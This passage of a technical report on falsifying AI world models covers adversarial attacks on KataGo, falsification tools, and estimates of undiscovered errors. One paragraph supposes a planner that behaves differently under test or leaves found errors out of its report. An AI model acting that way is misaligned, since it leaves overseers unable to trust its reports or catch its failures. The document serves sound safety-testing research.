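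Christiano objects that some failures will always be too hard for the adversary to find. He illustrates this by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. One machine would then reach the 16th failure in a day and the 24th in a year. A thousand machines would reach the 34th in a year. If 10,000 robots then planned for ten years with the same search method, they would reach the 41st, so they would encounter seven failures that the testing had missed.

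Self-attack therefore closes the gap for a single plan, and leaves it open for a fleet that makes millions of them.

Christiano suggests making it easier for the adversary to cause an error in testing than it will be for real conditions to cause one in deployment. One way is to let the adversary use inputs that could never occur. Adversarial world modelling already does this when it changes the model's internal state directly, without checking whether any real scene would produce that state. If no internal state in a certain range leads to a dangerous error, then no real scene that produces a state in that range does either. The drawback is false alarms, because some successful attacks will rely on states that no real scene would produce.

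Even then, somebody has to show that the adversary would have found any failure that exists. Christiano has also proposed mathematical verification and inspecting a system's internals. He thinks all of these approaches are difficult but sees no decisive reason they must fail.

### An adversary for superhuman Go programs

Researchers have tested how well self-attack works in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In KataGo, a leading Go program, a neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search tries out sequences of moves. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its own superhuman play had been testing the network for weaknesses for years.

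Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned by playing against frozen versions of KataGo, first early, weak ones and then stronger ones. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's internals.

The first adversary needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training computation. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

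They trained another adversary against the corrected version, using 14% of KataGo's training computation. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play well above human level. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

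The adversary played Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. Self-play had not exposed KataGo's weakness because a program that plays well against itself rarely makes such odd moves. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness either. A human expert then learned the adversary's strategy from its game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games.

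KataGo's self-play resembles an ordinary-goal run, because a strong searcher pursues its normal goal and the rules of the game determine the true result. The adversary resembles an error-seeking search because its objective was changed, and in Go only the adversary found the weakness.

### Defences that new adversaries broke

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting program and two defences of their own. For the first, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that adversary. For the second, they built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual kind of neural network, in case that network was the source of the weakness.

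| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 512 | 91%, with a new kind of attack |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions and examples of both attacks above, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
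| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences stopped the attacks that the programs had trained against. In the nine-round experiment, each new version learned to win more than 95% of games against the previous adversary. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. People find all of these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs learned to handle particular examples without learning how to handle this kind of ring in general.

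The defences also increased the computation that some attacks needed. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that program. But when the program searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, the same adversary won only 4%, and further training did not help. Another adversary won 42% even when the program searched far more positions per move, but its training used 26% as much computation as the program's.

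Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so they recommend faster ways of producing varied attacks. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or updating the program while someone is attacking it.

### How far Go carries over to world models

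Go should be an easy case for self-attack. The rules provide a perfect reference that takes almost no effort to use, each player has a limited number of moves, and the programs are far better than any human. A world model for a delivery robot has none of these advantages. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues from such results that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance as AI improves.

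There are also two reasons to expect less trouble outside games. KataGo faced an opponent that had trained against it and answered every move, but most of a robot's surroundings don't work against it, although a thief or a reckless driver might. And a safe system can refuse a plan it is unsure of, whereas a Go player has to respond to the opponent.

The errors are also different, because KataGo had a perfect model of what each move does to the board but misjudged who would win from the resulting position. Its failures are therefore evidence about learned judgements under heavy search, and only indirect evidence about predictions of physical events. Tian and colleagues' experiments bear more directly on world models, and in them the planner found the errors without an opponent.

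The Go results suggest that a falsification campaign can find errors, because purpose-built adversaries kept finding weaknesses, usually with much less computation than the program's own training had used. But a repaired program that beats every known attack may still lose to a new one, so after a repair the testers should train a new adversary instead of replaying the old attacks.

### Blind spots that the planner and model share

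A planner uses the world model to guide its search, so it tends to miss whatever the model leaves out. Models trained on the same wrong labels, such as those in the Wall data, can also make the same wrong prediction. That may be why penalising disagreement between models helped Tian and colleagues less than correcting the labels did. Adversarial retraining on mislabelled recordings would not correct the labels either.

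Some errors come from the encoder, the part of a world model that turns a camera image into a compressed description. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) prove in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* that adversarial training of the predictor cannot fix errors that arise because the encoder gives different situations the same description. If a wet road and a dry road get the same description, the predictor, which works only from that description, must predict the same braking distance for both, and at least one prediction will be wrong. This limit applies to the retrained DINO-WM models in the table above, because their encoder stayed fixed.

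The developers can still find such an error by choosing some starting situations without using the model and comparing the outcomes on the reference. Braking tests on wet and dry roads would reveal it quickly. To repair it, they have to retrain the encoder or add a sensor that can tell the two roads apart.

### When the reference is no better than the model

If the reference is a simulator, it has errors of its own. When the world model shares one of these errors, perhaps because it was trained on the simulator's output, the two predictions agree and the search misses the error.

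A search for the world model's errors will also find errors that only the reference has, and count them as the model's. If the reference were Sims's simulator, for example, the search might return a plan with rapid twitching that the world model predicts correctly and the simulator gets wrong. Retraining on that plan would add the simulator's bug to the world model.

Testers can catch some of these cases without a better simulator. Sims's twitching creatures gained energy from nowhere, and Feldt's aircraft came to a stop with almost no force acting on it. A check on conservation of energy and momentum could flag both. To catch the rest, testers need physical trials of a sample of plans, including some on which the model and reference agree. If nobody can run such trials, the campaign can show only that the model matches the simulator.

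### A planner upgraded later

A self-attack is limited by the strength of the planner that runs it, and a later planner may exploit different errors. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their adversaries against KataGo networks from different stages of training. An attack on the final network also worked on a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. Attacks on that early network did not work well on the later networks.

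The usual reply is that developers can repeat the attack with the new planner, which mostly requires more reference runs. Until they do, the result of a self-attack should apply only to the planners used in it.

### A planner that does not report what it finds

An advanced planner might behave differently during a test or leave some of the errors it finds out of its report. It could do this without intending to. For example, Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that evolved to stop replicating in a test environment that eliminated fast replicators. Testers can make the test resemble real use and have a separate program record every candidate plan and compare the outcomes, but the record will not contain plans the planner never considers during the test.

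## Combining different search methods and comparing what they find

A planner used to search its own world model for errors can miss some that a different search method would find. Testers can therefore run several methods, including the planner. They can also compare the results to estimate how many errors none of the methods found, although this estimate is often far too low.

Most of these methods are general sampling or optimisation techniques. Engineers now use them to test controllers, such as a car's automatic gearbox, against a written requirement. The same methods work on a world model if the requirement is that every prediction stays within the tolerance.

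### The robustness score

Many search methods require a measure of how close a passed test came to failing. They usually use the robustness score, which is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it breaks it. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a variable must stay below 1.0 and its two readings are 0.5 and 1.2. The margins are 0.5 and −0.2, and the score is the smaller of the two, −0.2, so the run fails.

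For a world model with tolerance τ, the score of a test is

ρ = min over steps t of [τ − d(ŝₜ, sₜ)],

where ŝₜ is the predicted state at step t, sₜ is the true state, and d is the distance between them. If a requirement has several parts that must all hold, its score is the lowest of their scores.

A guided search needs a score that falls as tests get closer to an error. Suppose a car's world model is exact except during emergency braking, when it is off by 12 metres. If the score is a tolerance of 2 metres minus the model's error, every test scores 2 unless it includes emergency braking, in which case it scores −10. The score doesn't change as tests get closer to emergency braking, so it can't guide the search there.

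The score can also hide a growing error in one quantity when another quantity has a smaller margin. Suppose the model must predict the car's speed to within 5 km/h and its engine speed to within 200 revolutions per minute. In a typical test, the predictions are off by 3 km/h and 50 revolutions per minute, so the margins are 2 and 150, and the score is the smaller one, 2. If a change of actions raises the engine-speed error to 190, that margin shrinks to 10 but the score stays at 2, so it doesn't show that the search has almost reached a counterexample.

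Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, call this the scale problem. Dividing each margin by its tolerance solves it in this example, because the score then falls from 0.4 to 0.05. ForeSee, one of the tools they describe, instead searches for which parts of the requirement to work on, and in what order, so it never compares their margins.

### How the methods search

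Random sampling ignores the results of earlier tests. It doesn't need a score to guide it, so it still works where the score is flat, and it finds errors that cover a good share of the cases wherever they lie. With 200 tests, it has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of missing an error that covers 5% of cases, but an 82% chance of missing one that covers 0.1%.

Grid sampling tests evenly spaced values of every input. It can miss an error narrower than the spacing, no matter how often the tester repeats the same grid. With ten values per input, two inputs require 100 tests and eight require 100 million. Sobol sequences avoid this growth by spreading any chosen number of tests evenly over the inputs.

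Evolutionary search can vary the best tests and also combine parts of them, so it can find errors that need several conditions at once, provided that each condition alone lowers the score. Simulated annealing changes a single test at a time. It accepts every change that lowers the score, and accepts a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T falls during the search, so changes that raise the score are accepted less often later on.

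Bayesian optimisation suits a slow reference because a few dozen tests may be enough if the score varies smoothly. After each test, it refits a statistical model of how the score depends on the inputs. This model predicts a score, with an uncertainty, for every untested case, and the search uses both to pick the most promising case to test next. But Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that the method can do much worse on complicated requirements, whose scores may not be smooth.

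Tree-based planning builds a test step by step, by keeping a tree of partial runs, picking one and extending it with a few more actions. It can reach errors that appear only after a long sequence of actions, because it keeps a promising beginning and varies what follows. But the reference has to restart from the middle of a run, which a simulator can do but a real robot usually can't. The method also fits poorly with requirements such as "the robot eventually arrives", because no partial run can violate them.

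A tester who knows the equations of motion can also work backwards from unsafe states to the situations that lead to them. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) applies this approach to controllers with noisy sensors and finds failures that random simulation rarely exposes.

Some searches replace a slow part of the test with a simpler stand-in program. ARIsTEO, for example, is designed for simulators that take hours per run. It fits a stand-in to a few runs, searches the stand-in for failures and checks each one on the real simulator. If a failure doesn't occur there, ARIsTEO refits the stand-in and searches again. The checks miss errors that the stand-in doesn't reproduce, because ARIsTEO checks only the failures it finds in the stand-in.

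Language models can propose tests from a description of the system. In the tool GLLMPro, GPT-5 receives the requirement being tested, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier tests. It then proposes up to eight new tests, and an ordinary program discards invalid or repeated ones. This method can quickly find errors that general knowledge suggests, such as a car exceeding a speed limit at full throttle, but it is less suited to finding errors that nobody would expect.

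### 200 failures from five materials

In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran six kinds of search within the guaranteed safe AI scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues. Their world model was CHGNet, a neural network that predicts the energy of a material and the forces on its atoms. They compared its predictions with those of density functional theory, a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation. The specification required CHGNet's errors to stay within limits over a stated range of materials. Machine-checked proofs showed that the safety claim followed from explicit assumptions, but not that the assumptions were true.

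Each search made 200 queries. Each query listed properties such as the heaviest element and the average atomic mass, and a program looked up stored results for the nearest real material. CHGNet failed on 93.2% of the materials in the benchmark, so almost any query would find a failure. Basu and Chakraborty therefore also counted how many different failing materials each search found.

| Search | Queries that found a failure | Different materials found |
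|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 87.0% | 138 |
| Random | 86.0% | 123 |
| Biased towards expected weak spots | 86.0% | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.5% | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for the highest failure rate, but its 200 failures came from only five materials. A grid and another evenly spread method did about as well as the random and Sobol searches.

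The language models concentrated on compounds of four or more elements, including very heavy ones, and found 36 materials that no other kind of search did. CHGNet wrongly predicted that these 36 were unstable. A tester who had dropped the language models because of their low counts would have missed these materials.

The ranking of the search methods depended on the model being tested. On a model that predicts how well drug molecules dissolve, the search biased towards expected weak spots had a failure rate of 80%, compared with 59% for random sampling. On models of small organic molecules, its failure rate was only 11.5%, compared with 33% for random sampling, because it had concentrated on large, polar molecules while the errors were spread more widely.

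### Finding failures faster and finding more kinds

Existing falsifiers are slow on systems that contain neural networks, and they tend to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. Shi and colleagues built a tool, Synthify, to address both weaknesses. They compared it with PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool, on eight simulated systems controlled by neural networks, including a quadcopter and a self-driving car.

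When PSY-TaLiRo tested the self-driving car, running the network took 79% of the time. Synthify replaces the network with a linear formula that imitates it:

steering = 0.207 × heading angle − 0.313 × distance from the centre line − 0.272.

Both tools search by simulated annealing. Synthify searches using the formula, then checks each failure with the real network. If the failure doesn't occur there, Synthify adjusts the formula slightly. It also splits the requirement into parts and tries to violate one at a time. With probability 0.9 it picks a part at random, and otherwise it picks the part with the lowest score so far.

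| Average result | PSY-TaLiRo | Synthify |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found a violation | 54.5% | 100% |
| Time to find one violation | 33.2 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Parts of the requirement broken | 35.3% | 83.9% |

The times cover only the five systems on which both tools found violations. On the self-driving car, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of both limits on the heading angle in 50 searches, but of neither limit on the distance from the centre line.

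Shi and colleagues also removed components of Synthify to see what each did. Without the stand-in formula, the success rate fell to 51.7% and the time for 50 searches rose from 97 to 781 seconds. Without the choice of parts, every search still succeeded, but Synthify broke only 46% of the parts, a loss that the success rate alone would not show.

The comparison somewhat favours Synthify, because Shi and colleagues chose the probability of 0.9 after trying eleven values on the same eight systems. They also left out seven systems that had shown no violations in earlier work, so the results are weak evidence about rare errors.

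The reference is usually the slow part of testing a world model, so a tester would build the stand-in for the reference. Each part of the requirement could be a separate quantity the model predicts, such as position, speed or heading.

### Reusing simulations

Elimelech and colleagues use tree-based planning to choose a system's surroundings instead of its actions, a method they call meta-planning. In their experiment, a neural network steers a simulated car along a winding track, and the search looks for obstacle layouts that make the car crash. Each point in the tree is a layout and the run it produced.

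The search makes a new layout by moving some of the obstacles in an old one. It then restarts the simulation from the moment the car's sensor would first have detected the change. Everything before that moment stays valid, so most new tests simulate only part of a run. The table shows how many control steps each method simulated before the first crash, averaged over 20 searches.

| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
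|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3,009 | 11,564 | 21,726 |
| Evolutionary search | 3,457 | 12,586 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 2,199 | 7,901 | 14,411 |
| Meta-planning | 1,766 | 4,703 | 7,518 |

The evolutionary search did worse than random sampling on the two shorter tracks. Meta-planning did best on all three tracks, partly because it tried fewer layouts. On the long track, it tried 110, compared with 240 for random sampling.

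This version of meta-planning used human-designed measures, such as how close a run came to a crash. A version without these measures still needed a third less simulation than random sampling on the long track, but 24% more on the short one. The experiment stopped each search at its first crash, so it doesn't show whether the methods would have found different kinds of crash.

### The 2026 falsification competition

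Every year, the ARCH competition compares falsification tools on a shared set of simulated systems. Eight tools took part in 2026. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner, because every tool had strengths and weaknesses and several skipped some requirements.

One requirement is that a car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. GLLMPro found a violation with its first simulation in all ten attempts, while random sampling found none in 15,000 simulations. A violation probably requires high throttle and almost no braking throughout, so many randomly chosen settings would have to be right at once. If four throttle settings and four brake settings each had to fall within a particular tenth of their range, only one random test in 100 million would meet all eight conditions.

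General knowledge of cars may have helped GPT-5, since the prompts included names such as "throttle" and "brake". Its training data may also have included the benchmark, which has been public for years. Testers can't count on either advantage with a new world model.

Random sampling did better than GLLMPro on a requirement about the spacing of five cars in a line. It found a violation in all ten attempts, after 37 simulations on average. GLLMPro found one in only seven attempts, and those took 251 on average.

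Part-X's statistics were badly misleading for another spacing requirement. The tool divides the possible inputs into regions and estimates the share of inputs that lead to failure. It found no failures in ten attempts and gave a 95% confidence interval from zero to zero. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the next input, found violations of the same requirement in eight of ten attempts, with a median of about 39 simulations. The failing region may be tiny, but a planner with good guidance could reach it too.

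### Whether two counterexamples have the same cause

Suppose random sampling finds that a delivery robot's world model underestimates the stopping distance on a wet ramp, and an evolutionary search finds the same problem on the wet floor of a loading bay. The two errors may share a cause, such as the model treating every wet surface as dry. Or they may have separate causes, such as the wrong slope for the ramp and the wrong floor material for the bay.

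Testers can investigate whether two counterexamples share a cause by changing one condition at a time. If both predictions are right when the surfaces are dry, water is probably the common factor. A trial repair provides stronger evidence. If the developers correct only the effect of water and both counterexamples disappear, the two had the same cause. Retraining the model on both cases would not settle the question, because it could fix two separate errors at once.

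When only one method finds an error, the tester can start the other method from that counterexample. If the second method then finds similar failures nearby, it can detect the error but couldn't reach it from its original starting points, perhaps because the score was flat in between. More varied starting points may help. If the second method scores the counterexample as a pass, its score or tolerance is unsuitable, and it will probably miss similar errors elsewhere.

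Testers should do this sorting before they count anything. Otherwise, one mistake about wet floors could appear in the campaign report as fifty errors.

### Estimating what both methods missed

Testers can estimate the total number of errors in a world model by applying a calculation known as capture-recapture to the errors that two search methods find. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and the share of marked fish in a later catch is roughly the share of all the fish that they marked.

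Suppose method A finds 30 errors and method B finds 20, with 12 in common. B found 12 of A's 30 errors, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the errors, then its 20 finds are 40% of the total, which must be 50. In general,

N ≈ a × b / m,

where a and b are the numbers that the two methods found, m is the number in common, and N is the estimated total. Together the methods found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different errors, so about 12 remain. With numbers this small, the standard error is about 6, so a total of 60 would also be plausible.

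The calculation assumes that B is just as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. But some errors are easy for both methods to find. Suppose the model has 100 errors, 36 easy and 64 hard. A finds 24 easy errors and 6 hard ones, and B finds 18 easy errors and 2 hard ones. B has found half of the easy errors, so on average its list includes 12 of A's 24. The two methods probably have no hard errors in common. The tester gets the same three numbers as before, 30, 20 and 12, and again estimates a total of 50. That estimate implies that 12 errors remain unfound, but the actual number is 62.

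Errors that neither method can reach don't affect the estimate, which would still be 50 even if the model had a thousand of them.

The estimate can also be too high if the methods concentrate on different areas. With only 2 errors in common, the formula gives 300, and with none in common it gives no estimate.

In the materials study, the estimate can be checked against a known total. In one comparison, GPT-5 found 6 failing materials and Claude Opus 4.5 found 18, with 3 in common, so the formula gives an estimate of 36 failing materials in total. But CHGNet failed on 93.2% of the 5,000 materials in the benchmark, or about 4,660. Random selections of 6 and 18 from that many would share even one material only about 2% of the time. The language models' searches were therefore concentrated on the same small group of compounds, which made the estimate too low by a factor of more than 100.

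A low estimate is therefore not a good reason to stop testing. Good–Turing estimates, which use the rate at which new errors are found, need only one search method, but they also can't count errors that method can't find.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Search methods are not independent just because they come from different teams. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested a similar assumption about software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority output. This works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

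Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. 23 versions were correct more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together, about ten times as often as they would have if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

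The experiment was on programs, so it is only indirect evidence about search methods. But the explanation probably applies to them too, because an error that is hard for one search to find is often hard for others.

World models can share errors as well. In Basu and Chakraborty's counts, CHGNet failed a force test on 1,553 of 5,000 materials, and a similar model, MACE, failed on 1,335 of those. If the failures had been independent, the overlap would have been about 1,140, so the counts contradict the paper's description of the failures as largely disjoint. Both models had trained on data from the same project. Agreement between two such models is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

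### Making the searches more independent

Changing only the search algorithm is often not enough. If an evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation use the same score and the same simulator, the same flat areas in the score hamper both, and both miss any error that the simulator shares with the world model. To avoid this, testers can give one method a different score, include random tests that need no score, and check a sample of cases on a better reference. They can also ask someone who hasn't seen the earlier results to choose tests by hand.

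Testers should first run each method without access to the others' results. If one method starts from another's counterexamples, it will find many of the same errors, and the capture-recapture estimate of the total number of errors will be too low. Once the testers have compared the results, they can start each method from the others' counterexamples to look for more errors nearby.

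## Estimating undiscovered errors from the rate of new finds

Capture-recapture needs at least two search methods, but a tester with only one can still learn something about what it missed from how often it finds new kinds of behaviour. If the last thousand tests revealed fifty, the next thousand will probably reveal others, but if they revealed none, the search has probably found most of what it is likely to find.

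### Software tests as a species count

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) developed this idea for fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He compares a fuzzer, the program that generates the inputs, to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest, sorts them into species and wants to know how many species remain undiscovered. Each test corresponds to one insect, and its species is whatever the tester chooses to record, such as the path the input takes through the program or the bug it triggers.

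The rare species in a sample are the best evidence about the species it missed. If many species turned up only once, many others probably escaped by chance, but if every species turned up dozens of times, few common ones can be missing. Böhme hypothesized that the same holds for software. He fuzzed six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the ecologists' estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the campaigns grew longer.

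The number of kinds of behaviour that remain unseen is much harder to estimate than the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next test shows something new. Suppose a million kinds each occur once in a trillion tests. A campaign of 10,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of producing any of them, so its results provide almost no information about how many there are, although together they add only one in a million to the discovery probability.

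### The Good–Turing estimate

The standard estimate of the discovery probability comes from wartime codebreaking. As The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine and needed the probability of events that had never yet occurred. Their estimate is

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

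To see why it works, suppose a falsifier has run n independent tests, each showing one kind of behaviour. The last test showed something new only if no other test showed the same kind. Because the tests are independent, any of them was equally likely to come last, so the share of tests whose kind was seen exactly once estimates the chance that the last test shows something new.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the probability that a test shows kind i. The chance that n − 1 tests miss kind i and the next one shows it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the discovery probability after n − 1 tests is, on average,

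Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The expected number of kinds of error seen exactly once in n tests is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected total probability of the kinds still unseen after n − 1 tests. The estimate is therefore right on average for n − 1 tests and very slightly too high for n.

If 12 kinds of error each appear exactly once in 10,000 tests, the estimated probability that the next test finds a new kind is 0.0012, or about one in 830. A second campaign of the same size could easily produce 8 or 16 such kinds by chance.

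### Campaigns that find no errors

A tester who counts only errors gets no useful estimate from a campaign that finds none, because f₁ is then zero. The estimated chance of finding an error is therefore also zero, however many tests the campaign ran.

Böhme's solution is to count ordinary behaviours as well. The first appearance of an error is always something new, so the residual risk, meaning the chance that the next test reveals an undiscovered error, can't exceed the discovery probability:

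residual risk ≤ discovery probability.

If the 10,000 tests above revealed no errors, the chance that the falsifier's next test reveals one is at most about 0.0012.

The inequality holds by definition, but the estimate can miss an error that occurs within a kind of behaviour the testers have already recorded. Suppose a delivery robot's world model mispredicts braking on a wet ramp only when the load exceeds 40 kilograms, and the testers record the surface but not the load. If one test in 5,000, on average, combines a wet ramp with a load that heavy, a campaign of 10,000 tests has a 14% chance of missing the error. Wet ramps appear hundreds of times with lighter loads, so they add nothing to f₁. The estimate could be zero while the true risk is one in 5,000. Testers can rely on the estimate only if any undiscovered error would occur in a behaviour they record as new.

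### Kinds of behaviour in a world model

Software testers usually count the parts of a program that each test runs. This doesn't work for most learned world models, because a neural network typically performs the same calculations on every input, and a single test would cover all of its code. Testers need another way to sort tests into kinds. They could use:

- the conditions of the test, such as the surface, slope, load and manoeuvre
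- the events that occur in the reference, such as a skid followed by a collision
- the parts of the simulator's code that run, if the reference is a simulator with separate code for, say, a wheel leaving the ground
- the size of the disagreement between model and reference, in bands such as "under a quarter of the tolerance"

Grouping tests by the model's own internal description is riskier. If the encoder gives wet and dry roads the same description, tests on both would count as one kind, and the estimate would miss the resulting error.

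How finely testers group the tests matters as much as the basis for grouping them. The estimate is 1 if they record every position to the millimetre, because all 10,000 tests then differ, and 0 if they distinguish only "moving" from "stationary". Testers can reasonably count two tests as the same kind if a correct prediction for one would lead an engineer to expect a correct prediction for the other.

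Testers should settle the grouping before the campaign, because afterwards they could merge rare kinds until the estimate looked good. They can also report the estimate at two or three levels of fineness to show how much it depends on the grouping. It might be 0.0001 with 50 kinds and 0.02 with 5,000.

### Several new behaviours in one test

One test can show several kinds of behaviour, such as a wet surface, a skid and a collision. The Good–Turing formula then estimates the average number of new kinds per test, which is at least as large as the chance that a test shows anything new, and sometimes far larger.

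*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a short branch and a rarely used branch about a thousand steps long. After 99 tests, four steps have occurred exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The 100th test is the first to take the long branch, and it raises the number of steps seen once to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

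Their dependency-aware estimator counts the tests that contain at least one kind of behaviour seen in no other test, and divides by n. Counting tests instead of kinds follows directly from imagining each test as the last one run, because a test with several behaviours would have shown something new if any one of them appeared in no other test. In the example, the estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03.

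A program can calculate this without storing every test. For each test that reveals new kinds of error, it keeps a list of those kinds. When a kind appears again in a later test, the program deletes it from its list. The number of tests to count is the number of lists that aren't empty.

Lee and Böhme compared the two estimates on eight programs, with 24-hour campaigns of unguided fuzzing, each repeated 20 times. To find the true discovery probability at any point, they ran as many more tests as they had already run and counted how many showed something new. The median error of the dependency-aware estimator was a fifth of Good–Turing's. The table gives examples of how many minutes a tester would have run before stopping, given a rule to stop once the discovery probability fell below a threshold.

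| Program | Threshold | Actually reached | Good–Turing | Dependency-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 356 | 7 |
| Freetype2 | 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 355 | 92 |
| Libjpeg | 1 in 1,000,000 | 469 | 1,065 | 572 |
| Zlib | 1 in 10,000,000 | 241 | 693 | 551 |
| Libpcap | 1 in 100,000,000 | 2 | 781 | 567 |

Both estimates did badly on Libpcap, where new behaviour was so rare that the campaign had little to count.

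The greater accuracy removes a safety margin, because an estimate that is right on average is sometimes too low. After an hour of one Freetype2 run, the dependency-aware estimator predicted that 57 tests would show something new if as many tests were run again, but 61 did.

Both estimates exceed the true chance of finding a new bug by a larger margin, because most new behaviours are harmless. In four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find within a day, the dependency-aware estimate was typically about 40 to 350 times that chance, and the Good–Turing estimate was about 125 to 3,600 times. A tester whose campaign has found no errors can't measure this margin, because it depends on the errors that remain.

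### Guided searches learn as they go

Both estimates require independent tests, but a guided search chooses each test using the results of earlier ones. Suppose a guided falsifier produces its first skid at test 5,000 and then tries 200 variations of it. The record now contains about 200 skids, so skidding no longer counts as a kind of error seen only once. But the search would not have produced the later skids without the first, so imagining that one of the skids came last no longer shows how surprising it was.

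The estimate therefore falls quickly after each find, even though the search may be moving closer to other new behaviours. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that the standard estimates are systematically and substantially too low for guided fuzzing. An engineer who relied on those estimates might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. Böhme's 2018 result, which also came from a guided fuzzer, was much more reassuring.

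The 2021 paper proposed two types of correction. A guided fuzzer keeps a collection of promising inputs, called seeds, and makes new tests by varying them. The Reset estimator counts only the kinds seen once since the fuzzer added its latest seed or last few seeds. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each seed, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks its seed.

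When Lee and Böhme tested both on eight programs, the Reset estimator was on average about 2,600 times too low. The Mean Local estimator was about 70 times too high, and a dependency-aware version of it about 33 times too high. That average covers a range from roughly twice the true value for Sqlite3 to almost 700 times for Jsoncpp. One cause is that seeds the fuzzer has just added have few tests of their own and get high estimates by default.

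An estimate 33 times too high leads testers to run a campaign longer than necessary, but one 2,600 times too low leads them to stop while the search is still finding new behaviour. The Mean Local estimators are therefore safer, even when their absolute errors are larger.

Testers can also avoid the problem by separating the search from the measurement. Once a cross-entropy search has finished, for example, they can freeze its final Gaussian and draw independent tests from it. The standard estimate is valid for those tests.

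The same approach works for the planner. Its search inside the world model is guided, but if its settings and the model are frozen, its plan for one goal doesn't affect its plan for the next. If the testers also draw the goals independently, each finished plan is an independent test.

### When kinds seen once equal kinds seen twice

A proposed stopping rule for guided fuzzing is to wait until the number of kinds seen once equals the number seen twice. According to the proposal, guidance by then helps so little that it no longer distorts the estimates. From then on, the number of kinds seen once should also be at least as large as the number still unseen.

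If 1,000 kinds of error are equally common, then after about 2,000 tests the number of kinds seen exactly once is about the same as the number seen exactly twice, at about 271 each. About 135 kinds remain unseen, half the number seen once.

But the proof covers only that case. If we add 10,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion tests, the two counts after 2,000 tests are still about 271, but more than 10,000 kinds are unseen. A rare error in a world model could well be one of these unseen kinds.

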